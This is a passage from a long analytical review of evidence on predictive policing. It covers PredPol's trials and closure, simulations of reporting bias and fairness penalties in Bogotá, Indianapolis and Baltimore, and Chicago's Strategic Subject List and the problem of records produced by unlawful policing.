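Two of the paper's three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as they disclosed in it. Both also co-wrote the earlier paper by Mohler and colleagues on crime in the same experiment. Of its five other authors, three sat on PredPol's board of advisers and two worked for the police forces involved. Random assignment and published counts leave less room for a conflict of interest to affect the results, but the authors still chose which comparisons to emphasise.

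### Whether the patrols cut crime

Mohler and colleagues first tested how well each method predicted crime on days when officers did not have its map. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while random squares would have contained 1.0%. In two areas covered by the Kent police in England, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. Random squares there would have contained 0.1%.

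These figures look much better than those from Plainfield partly because they give the share of crimes that were predicted, rather than the share of predictions that came true. In Southwest, the algorithm correctly predicted 46 crimes with about 4,700 squares, so roughly 1% of its predictions came true. PredPol's founders and its critics were therefore describing fairly similar performance with different measures.

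Kent's officers never received the maps, so only the Los Angeles trial could test the effect on crime. The researchers compared the number of crimes each day with the number of minutes that officers spent in the marked squares. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrolling, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a reduction of 7.4%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 14%. The estimated reduction for the analysts' maps was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant either.

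The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the map officers received was chosen at random but the time they spent in the squares was not. Officers patrolled the squares when they had time to spare. On a day with many burglaries, they would be busy answering calls and patrol the squares less, so crime would be higher on days with less patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing.

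Comparing the two sets of days directly avoids this problem. Foothill had 346 targeted crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. If using the algorithm instead of the analysts lowered crime by 4%, the Southwest totals would differ by about 40, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did, but poor evidence that it prevented more.

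Other evidence on PredPol is no stronger. In Atlanta, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that tried the software in 2013, while it rose in the other zones. But before-and-after comparisons like this can reflect many changes besides the software. The Los Angeles inspector general later found too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime there.

Randomised trials of other forecasting systems have had mixed results. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own statistical model, but the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime compared with similar areas, according to the R Street Institute.

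Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues tested three ways of using forecasts from HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020). They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In one group, officers only heard about the predicted squares at the start of their shift. Two other groups also assigned a car to patrol the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The fourth group worked as usual without the software. Property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower with marked cars than in the districts without the software, and slightly higher with unmarked cars or a briefing alone.

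The 31% reduction was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 73% less crime to 78% more. The areas were so small that those in a typical district without the software had only about one property crime a week during the patrolled shifts. A 31% reduction would prevent about one crime every three or four weeks in each district and would require a police car for eight hours a day. Violent crime was even rarer, and Ratcliffe and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion about it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of an extra police car.

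The most encouraging result comes from a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh by Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*. They divided each of the city's six police zones in half and each week gave officers the predicted hot spots in only one half, alternating between the two. The 36 hot spots on the list at any time covered 0.5% of the city. Officers patrolled each for an average of 35.5 minutes a day, on foot or by car.

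The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults than the hot spots that officers did not know about, a reduction of 25.3%. These figures imply about 71 crimes compared with 95, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in 16. In their own analysis, which took account of the number of patrols, the researchers found a much clearer effect. They also found that only foot patrols reduced crime. But officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the places and times they walked may have differed in other ways. There was no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring streets.

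Pittsburgh's police had instructions to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. In more than 24,000 patrols, counting the 30 minutes after each one, they made four arrests. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The number of Black and other non-white victims of serious violence was 39.7% lower in the patrolled hot spots, a benefit that counts of arrests or predictions would not show. The arrest figures don't cover stops or searches, and the researchers said further studies should examine how such patrols affect relations with residents.

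This experiment is evidence for sending officers to hot spots, but it gives little support for complicated software. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had first tested ten forecasting methods, including one of the same type as PredPol's, on old records. For the small areas that police can realistically patrol, a simple count of each square's violent crimes over recent months worked best. They used this count to choose half of the hot spots, and chose the other half with a neural network meant to find short-lived outbreaks of violence that the count would miss. The hot spots chosen by the count accounted for 19 of the 24 crimes prevented.

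### What became of PredPol

Police departments had been leaving PredPol for years before it closed. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020. Of the 13 departments that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using it. The police chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, called it "a useless tool", though police in Decatur, Georgia, said it helped them decide where to patrol. Only Elgin's police directly expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities. Most of the other complaints were that the software was clumsy or gave officers information they already had.

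PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and began to put more emphasis on software for managing patrols. By 2022 it was offering the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated daily predictions, and San Ramon chose the cheapest.

In August 2023 the head of SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, told investors that it was negotiating to buy parts of Geolitica and take over its customers, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of that year. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code.

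SoundThinking already had its own forecasting software, having bought HunchLab in 2018. Departments that moved from Geolitica could therefore still receive predictions, but they would come from a different program, and the accuracy figures from Plainfield and Los Angeles would not apply to it. SoundThinking (2026) still lists ResourceRouter among its products for police.

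## Victim reports and fairness adjustments in Bogotá, Indianapolis and Baltimore

PredPol's founders answered their critics partly by pointing out that most predictive policing software forecasts crimes that victims report, such as burglary. Researchers have used simulated or historical crime data to test whether relying on victim reports reduces bias, and whether building a fairness rule into the algorithm does. In this section, bias means either that a district's share of patrols differs from its share of crime or that one group of residents gets more patrols per person than another. Police usually cannot remove both disparities.

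### When some districts report less

Suppose district A has 100 burglaries in a year and district B has 60. Victims report 20% of the burglaries in A and 50% of those in B, so the police learn of 20 in A and 30 in B. A program trained on these reports will rank B above A, although A has two-thirds more burglaries. If patrols are proportional to the forecast, A gets 40% of them instead of 62.5%.

This error can occur without a feedback loop. The filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed would not correct it, because the filter keeps every reported incident.

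In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) estimated how large such errors could be in Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes, for each of 19 districts, how many were victims of crime and how many of those victims told the police. Few cities have figures this detailed. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% in Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

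The researchers needed a city in which they knew about every crime, so they simulated one:

1. A program generated six years of crimes on a map of Bogotá, using a formula similar to PredPol's.
2. The researchers deleted crimes at random until each district had the number implied by its population and the survey.
3. They made a second set of data by keeping each crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate, such as 13% in Usaquén.

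They then trained one forecasting program on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. For each of 189 days, both programs picked out the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

The program trained on all crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The one trained on reported crimes chose only 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where 18% of residents were victims, the highest rate in the city. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, the same program chose 126.1% of the true number, an average of 3.3 squares too many.

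The researchers also calculated how much crime a square needed to become a hot spot. With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in districts that regularly had hot spots. (The figures are low because the simulation scaled the population down to a fortieth.) With only reported crimes, it varied widely:

| District | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate in a predicted hot spot |
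|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. A much simpler program, which averaged each square's past crimes and gave recent ones more weight, produced similar errors. This suggests that the errors came from the reports rather than from PredPol's formula.

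Both rich and poor districts lost patrols. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had a low reporting rate, and Akpinar and colleagues suggest that this was because it had more burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low rate, at 17%. Reporting rates can also change. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. A program trained on reports would count this drop in reporting as a drop in crime and send fewer patrols.

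For a victim's report to enter the data, the police also have to record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crimes.

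### Correcting for missing reports

If police know the reporting rates, they can divide each district's reports by its rate. In the example, 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 and 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60, which are the true numbers. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this on the forecasts, most districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but the program often chose the wrong squares within those districts.

Suppose district A's 100 burglaries are spread evenly over ten streets, and victims report an average of two of the ten burglaries on each street. By chance, about one street in nine will have no reports, and about one in eight will have four or more. Dividing the reports by the reporting rate of 0.2 gives an estimate of zero burglaries for a street with no reports and at least 20 for a street with four or more. The estimated total for the district is about right, but the ranking of its streets is mostly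 due to chance.

A better correction would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. These surveys would have to ask where the crime happened, because existing ones usually record only where the victim lives. Without a survey, researchers can look for places whose records differ from those of similar places. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes this approach, but warns that these differences are not estimates of the crime missing from the records.

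The exact figures for Bogotá depend on the simulation's assumptions that patrols neither prevent crime nor affect how often people report it. The errors would be smaller in a city where reporting rates varied less. Still, the study shows that using victims' reports is not enough to make forecasts fair, even if every officer records them honestly.

### A penalty for unequal patrols

Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, left the crime data alone and changed the program's goal. PredPol's method normally chooses the parameters that make the recorded crimes most probable. The researchers subtracted a penalty for unequal patrols:

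quantity to maximise = fit to the recorded crimes − χ × F

To calculate F, the program finds what share of each racial group lives in the day's 50 flagged squares and averages this over all days. It squares the difference between each pair of groups' averages and adds up the results. If the flagged squares contained on average 3% of a city's Black residents and 1% of its white residents, that pair would add 0.02², or 0.0004. The number χ sets how much accuracy the program gives up for equality. The researchers set it at 100 million because the squared differences are so small.

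The researchers also gave the program the number of Black, Hispanic and white residents in each area so that it could move patrols between groups. It could then raise or lower an area's predicted crime according to who lived there. This is the opposite of deleting race from the data, and it means the predictions are no longer simply estimates of crime.

The researchers trained the program on crimes in Indianapolis from 2012 and tested it on crimes from 2013. Without the penalty, Hispanic residents received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the penalty, patrols were nearly equal for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents. The hot spots moved towards the city centre and mostly white areas in the north and south.

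The penalty made the program much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes in the flagged squares by the share of the city's area those squares covered. The original program scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised one, depending on the crime. *New preprint* (Wheeler, 2018), a blog post about a different method, describes a similar trade-off. In a hypothetical example, perfect equality lowered the effectiveness of patrols from 30 crimes to 17. Wheeler thought police could more realistically promise not to make existing racial disparities worse.

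Mohler and colleagues point out that the penalised program was still 6 to 15 times as accurate as random guessing, while human analysts in Los Angeles had scored below 3 in an earlier trial. By the same measure, the analysts in Kent were dozens of times better than random because their squares covered a much smaller share of the area, so these scores cannot be compared between cities.

Some of the lost accuracy may not matter, because the test measures accuracy against recorded crimes. If police records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, a program that does not reproduce the exaggeration will seem less accurate than it is. But if more people in those neighbourhoods really are victims, the penalty takes patrols away from those people. In the Pittsburgh experiment, patrolled hot spots had far fewer Black and other non-white victims of serious violence, and an equality rule could remove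 such a benefit. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the right choice depends on the city and its data.

### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Ensign and colleagues instead wanted patrols in proportion to crime. Mohler and colleagues describe their own goal as similar, but the two agree only if every group has the same crime rate. Suppose that two districts have different rates and share 40 hours of patrol:

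| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Burglaries | 300 | 100 |
| Patrol hours, equal per resident | 20 | 20 |
| Patrol hours, in proportion to crime | 30 | 10 |

Under the equal split, the second district gets three times as much patrol per burglary. Under the proportional split, the first district gets three times as much patrol per resident. No algorithm can avoid this, because of a simple identity:

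patrols per resident = patrols per crime × crimes per resident

When crimes per resident differ, patrols per crime and patrols per resident cannot both be equal unless no patrols are sent at all. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, note a similar problem in criminal justice risk forecasts, which usually cannot satisfy all the common definitions of group fairness at once.

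The choice depends partly on whether residents see patrols mainly as protection or as a burden. It also depends on the true crime rates, which police don't know.

### PredPol and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police would still send officers to hot spots without PredPol, so the practical question is whether its forecasts are worse than an ordinary crime map. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of Baltimore, where police began to adopt predictive policing in 2018. The simulation used the city's crime records and covered 300 days from 1 January 2019.

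Each day, one of three programs predicted crime in every neighbourhood. The first used PredPol's formula. The other two drew hot-spot maps by placing a smooth bump on the location of each past crime and adding the bumps together. One map used the past month's crimes and the other used a year's. Neither gave recent crimes extra weight.

The simulation then assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood that day, so one officer would detect half of the crimes there, two would detect 75% and three 87.5%. Detected crimes entered the data for the next day's forecast. The eight settings were all the combinations of three choices:

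- 40 or 400 officers
- all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults
- only detected crimes in the new data, or also a random 40% of all crimes, to represent reports from the public

Semsar and colleagues ran each setting 20 times and calculated five measures. Accuracy was the share of crimes that officers detected. Two racial gaps compared the average Black neighbourhood with the average white one, one by share of officers and the other by that share divided by share of crime. A neighbourhood counted as Black if it had more Black residents than residents of any other group. The last two measures were Gini coefficients, one for officers and one for officers per crime. A Gini coefficient is 0 if every neighbourhood gets the same and close to 1 if a single neighbourhood gets everything. They left out three neighbourhoods that were neither Black nor white.

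Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate program in seven of the eight settings. It detected about 13 percentage points more of the crime than the one-month map, but only 1.3 points more than the one-year map. It also distributed officers most evenly between neighbourhoods in six settings. Its racial gap was the smallest in six settings when measured relative to crime, and in five when measured by share of officers. By the second measure, the programs differed by only about a tenth of an officer per neighbourhood in a force of 400.

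PredPol's advantage did not always last. By the final day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. The table gives the number of settings in which each disparity grew during the simulation:

| Disparity | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

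Unevenness also grew much faster with PredPol than with the one-year map, presumably because PredPol gives more weight to recent crimes, including those its own patrols have just detected. It often grew fast with the one-month map too, and that map's racial gap in share of officers changed fastest in five settings. When the researchers varied the reporting rate from 0% to 60%, PredPol's averages mostly remained better, but the order in which the racial gaps grew was not consistent.

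A shrinking racial gap was not necessarily an improvement. If a program starts by assigning more officers to Black neighbourhoods and gradually moves them to white ones, the gap falls to zero and then grows in the other direction. This kind of reversal was under way in every setting where a racial gap shrank.

### Patrols that moved towards white neighbourhoods

When PredPol used data on all recorded crimes, it shifted officers towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The ten neighbourhoods that most often received far more than their share of officers included Mount Vernon and Canton, and all but Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill were white. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods instead. Among the city's highest-crime neighbourhoods, white ones had a much larger share of all crime than of assaults, which probably explains much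 of the difference.

These are changes over time, and Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. The Oakland study used drug crimes, while Baltimore's data covered serious violent and property crimes but not drug offences, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Baltimore result shows that the direction of the disparity depends on which crimes a department enters. A city that tests its software on one type of crime therefore cannot assume that the result applies to another.

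Unlike Mohler and colleagues, Semsar and colleagues found that accuracy and evenness between neighbourhoods tended to go together, partly because their detection rule gives a higher accuracy score when officers are spread out. If two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each, two officers in the same neighbourhood will detect 7.5 crimes on average, while one officer in each will detect 10 in total. The racial gaps had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Neither result shows that a department could impose equal patrols without losing accuracy, because the researchers compared different programs and settings and did not add a fairness rule to any of them.

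### What the Baltimore simulation assumes

The simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so it measures how each program changes the pattern in the records but not how far the records differ from actual crime.

The Baltimore simulation also applies one reporting rate, 40%, to every neighbourhood and type of crime. Semsar and colleagues calculated this as an average of national rates, which vary greatly: in 2018, American victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to figures cited by Akpinar and colleagues. The simulation therefore omits the differences in reporting between districts that caused the errors in Bogotá, and adding them could change which program is fairest.

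The simulation assumes that patrols never prevent crime and have a 50% chance of detecting it. That chance is implausibly high for burglary, since an officer somewhere in the neighbourhood would rarely notice one. The simulated PredPol also assigns officers to whole neighbourhoods at random, in proportion to predicted crime. The real software ranks small squares, which probably concentrates patrols more.

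All eight settings use the same city and period, so a result found in six of them is much weaker evidence than the same result in six out of eight cities would be. The study is most useful for comparing PredPol with a hot-spot map. It gives good reason to doubt that replacing PredPol with the map would make patrols fairer, but it can't be used to predict what either would do in Baltimore.

### Rebalancing the training data

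A police department could also try to balance its training data by race, as translation researchers have tried to balance theirs by gender. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) tested this with Baltimore's 2019 records. Their program learned where crimes had been recorded and generated 60 patrol locations in a similar pattern. They then replaced 30% of the recorded crimes with synthetic ones, divided equally between racial groups, and retrained the program.

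| Training data | Crimes detected, Black residents | Crimes detected, white residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.44% | 6.70% | 0.51 |
| Rebalanced | 4.93% | 1.59% | 3.11 |

(The simulation assigned each crime to a racial group according to the makeup of the neighbourhood.)

Rebalancing reversed the disparity but left the gap at 3.3 percentage points. Barman and Barman attribute this to the fixed number of officers, which makes one group's gain another's loss. But a fixed number of officers can still be divided more evenly. The researchers tried only one level of replacement, and a lower one might have come closer to equality.

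The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the main results for program-directed patrols in Baltimore in 2019, the average ratio is 15,714, meaning that officers were thousands of times more likely to detect crimes involving Black residents than those involving white residents. In a test of the same city and year at the default settings, the ratio is about 0.08, so they were about one-twelfth as likely. The rebalancing experiment starts from a ratio of 0.51. Barman and Barman attribute the highest ratio to officers detecting almost no crimes in white areas, but in the other two results the detection rate was higher for white residents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rebalancing, although it illustrates how a correction of arbitrary size can overshoot.

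## Chicago's Strategic Subject List and records of unlawful policing

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used software that scored individuals instead of places. It is the best-known American case of person-based prediction. In this section, bias refers both to a disparity, since a disproportionate share of the people scored were Black, and to possible error, since some of the records behind the scores came from unlawful policing.

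### From shared arrests to risk scores

The department's Strategic Subject List, which officers nicknamed the heat list, was meant to identify people likely to become a "party to violence", as either the victim or the offender in a shooting. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, and the department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them.

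Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) explain in *Predictions put into practice* that the first version used only joint arrests. If police arrested Alan and Ben together and Ben was later murdered, Alan had a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police arrested Carl with Alan but never with Ben, Carl had a second-degree link. The program added up each person's links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve in which each extra link raised the risk by more than the last. For people with many links, the curve gave odds of being murdered thousands of times higher than the general public's. The researchers thought this was probably an artefact of the curve, and the program capped such scores at "500+".

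Each of Chicago's 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest-scoring people and anyone else who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff also chose names based on their own intelligence, so the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013 were not simply the highest scorers.

By the fifth version, the program had dropped shared arrests and used eight variables:

- times the person had been shot
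- times the person had been a victim of aggravated assault or battery
- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

The sixth version, launched in January 2019 under another name, left out drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into risk tiers.

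The list also became much larger. Later versions gave a score to everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, and 399,412 people had one by July 2018. Having a score therefore didn't mean that someone was rated as dangerous.

Police used the scores to choose people for "custom notifications", home visits that combined an offer of social services with a warning. The director of a violence reduction group working with the police called this approach "the carrot and the stick" in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The scores were also part of the department's strategy against gangs, and could help qualify someone for a programme that prosecuted repeat offenders more harshly. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports.

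### Robert McDaniel

In the summer of 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in the Austin neighbourhood. McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction and no gun violations, according to Knight Science Journalism. The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) reports that his visitors told him he was more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to shoot someone or be shot. A social worker offered help finding a job or mental health care, and the police said they would be watching him.

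Press reports quoted in MetaFilter's *Welcome to the Chicago Precrime Department* (2014) suggest why McDaniel was on the list. Police had once arrested him on a marijuana charge with a childhood friend, who was fatally shot in 2012. The arrest gave McDaniel a first-degree link to a shooting victim, and the first version of the program could give him a high score even if he had committed no violence himself.

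McDaniel told The Verge that officers then began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers. They searched its safe, found a little marijuana and charged him with possession. He did not contest the charge because he could not afford to. Neighbours who had seen the police leave without arresting him suspected that he was an informant, and they grew more suspicious when a documentary crew came to film him. Some time later, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* blames the programme for both this shooting and a second one.

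McDaniel believes that the list caused the violence it had predicted. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on his own account. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police documents, and the department declined to comment on his case. Even if his account is accurate, one case cannot show that the list raised the risk of being shot, because the list was designed to pick out people whose risk was already high.

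His visit also seems to have been unusual at the time. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood found that only one district made such visits during the 2013 pilot, and fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived there. Most commanders told officers to call on listed people at home or to make contact if they noticed them. In 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

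### What the RAND evaluation found

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, of RAND, studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people over the following year. The department refused to assign people at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who were not on the list but had been arrested before and had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, criminal history, police contacts and links.

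The match was good but not perfect. The average risk score was 269 for people on the list and 209 for the weighted comparison group, so the researchers also adjusted for the remaining difference. They could not adjust for anything headquarters staff knew about people that was not in the data.

| Outcome within a year | Likelihood compared with similar people not on the list | p-value |
|---|---|---|
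| Being shot | 0.80 times | 0.58 |
| Being murdered | 1.04 times | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 0.01 |

The list therefore had no detectable effect on whether people became victims. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on murder, because only three listed people were murdered. Even if the police had prevented those three murders, Chicago's total of 405 homicides that year would have fallen by less than 1%.

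Chicago's decline in homicides had evidently begun before the Strategic Subject List existed. After the list came out, there were 3.9 fewer homicides a month than the long-term pattern predicted. To test whether the list was responsible, the researchers repeated the calculation as if it had come out in each of the six previous months. Every false date produced a larger drop, from 4.1 to 6.3 homicides a month.

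The result for shooting arrests is statistically significant but fragile. It is based on nine people on the list and the equivalent of five in the comparison group. The researchers also tested five outcomes, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong around 5% to 7% of the time.

If the effect is real, police attention might have led listed people to commit more shootings, or police might have been quicker to arrest them for shootings. The department told the researchers that officers looked at the list for possible suspects when a shooting occurred. This supports the second explanation, as does the lack of a similar rise in victimisation. Listed people were also 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police, but this extra contact did not explain the arrests.

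Police may have solved some shootings by using the list to find suspects. But a man with murdered friends, whom the program had identified as a potential victim, could also come under suspicion because he was on the list. An arrest would then count as violence on his record and raise his score in later versions of the list, much as patrols in the Oakland simulation generated records that led to more patrols.

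*Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, reports that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges, and that those with earlier drug arrests accounted for the difference. This is consistent with police arresting them on weaker evidence, although being eligible did not mean being on the list.

### The department's defence

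The police replied that RAND had tested an obsolete program. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, they said the first version dated from August 2012 and the fifth, already in use, was "significantly improved". According to the developers, 29% of the top 400 people on an updated list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the RAND study, 6.8% of the people on the first list had been victims of a shooting or arrested for one within a year.

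Some of that improvement may be real, since a history of being shot is probably more informative than the murder of a friend's friend. But if "involved" includes arrests, as it did in the RAND study, officers who looked for suspects on the list could have made its predictions seem more accurate. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later pointed out that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

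Police also argued that the list identified people in real danger. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes Shaquon Thomas, a 19-year-old rapper with a score above 500, who died in a shooting in May 2015. The program had correctly identified his risk, but this did not prevent his death. Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, blamed the pilot's failure more on how police carried it out than on the idea of prediction. He told Fortune (2016) that the program "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to find suspects.

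### Who had a score

About a third of Chicago's residents are Black, but 77% of the 426 people on the pilot list were. The unweighted comparison group of 17,754 people was 77.5% Black. The final selection of names therefore did not add to the disparity, which was already present among people whose arrests linked them to homicide victims.

In the later versions, arrests alone determined who received a score, so the racial make-up of people with scores matched that of people arrested. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites an analysis which found that 56% of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score. This means that police had arrested more than half of them within a few years, which is striking in itself. It does not mean that the program rated most of them as dangerous.

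Richardson and colleagues also report that more than a third of the people in the published data had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. This conflicts with the Inspector General's finding that only people with an arrest received scores. The published data probably included only certain kinds of arrest, such as those for drugs, weapons or violence, so someone arrested for anything else appeared never to have been arrested.

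### Arrests without convictions

The Inspector General objected mainly that the variables treated an arrest as proof of a crime. An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them. People who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. According to Richardson and colleagues, a police directive called for "the highest possible charges". Someone could therefore be punished more severely partly because of an offence of which no court had convicted them.

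This objection concerns fairness and does not depend on whether arrests predict shootings. An arrest that did not lead to a conviction might still be a sign that a person was in danger, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General took no position on that. It recommended that future programs treat arrests with and without convictions differently.

The review also found basic mistakes. The department did not update any scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for more than two years without their score changing. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. Others showed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. According to the review, such errors affected a small percentage of people.

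Misunderstanding among officers may have done more harm. In the data, 16.3% of people with scores were identified as gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was in a gang. Every officer could look up the scores. Senior staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access to them, but the county sheriff did, and prosecutors sometimes received them.

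The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. The immediate reasons seem to have been practical. The federal grant had ended in September, the department had no plan to replace the money, and it had never obtained the program's code from the university. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, cited years of criticism and a study showing the system to be ineffective, and said the police should never have used it.

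### Data from years of unlawful policing

Even an arrest that led to a conviction may have begun with an illegal stop or a false report. Richardson and colleagues use the term "dirty data" for records produced or distorted by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. They found 13 places, including Baltimore, New York and Seattle, where predictive tools were developed or used during official investigations or court-supervised settlements concerning such policing. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to the tools. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

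These numbers do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose places with documented misconduct. Data described as "available" to a tool was also not necessarily used by it. The misconduct is well established, but the evidence that it affected predictions varies widely among the three places the researchers examined most closely.

Chicago has the strongest link between unlawful policing and the data used in a predictive system. The ACLU of Illinois concluded in a 2015 report that many police stops in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. Federal investigators who reviewed records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional use of force and officers' reports that video contradicted. Some of the false reports had led to wrongful arrests and convictions. The Strategic Subject List used the same department's arrest records from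 the same years, so its data almost certainly included some unlawful arrests. Nobody has measured how many there were or how much they changed anyone's score. Stops were not among the eight variables used for scoring, so an illegal stop would have affected a score only if it led to an arrest.

In 2011, a federal report found that New Orleans police had made unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and that racial disparities in arrests of young people were too large to explain by differences in offending. The next year, the city began using software from the data company Palantir to map social networks and identify people at risk of violence. According to city presentations, the software used police reports and records of street encounters, among other sources. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had corrected this data.

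Richardson and colleagues also point out that New Orleans's analysis described the people involved in violent and gang crime as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group that police had targeted. This is weak evidence of contamination. Police rarely fail to record a murder, so accurate data on victims could have produced much the same description. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. New Orleans ended the arrangement in 2018 after public backlash over its secrecy.

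The case of Maricopa County, Arizona, is mostly a warning that records of biased policing could reach predictive tools. A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. There is no evidence that the office had a predictive tool, but several cities in the county used or tested one. Mesa, for example, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016 and belonged to a network through which police agencies shared data. Richardson and colleagues could not establish that any of these tools received the sheriff's records.

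PredPol also used reported crimes, so traffic stops would probably have had little direct effect on its forecasts. But federal investigators said the sheriff's conduct had created a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes, which could have affected the forecasts. As in the Bogotá simulation, police following the forecasts would then send too few patrols to the neighbourhoods where people reported less.

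### Whether the records can be cleaned

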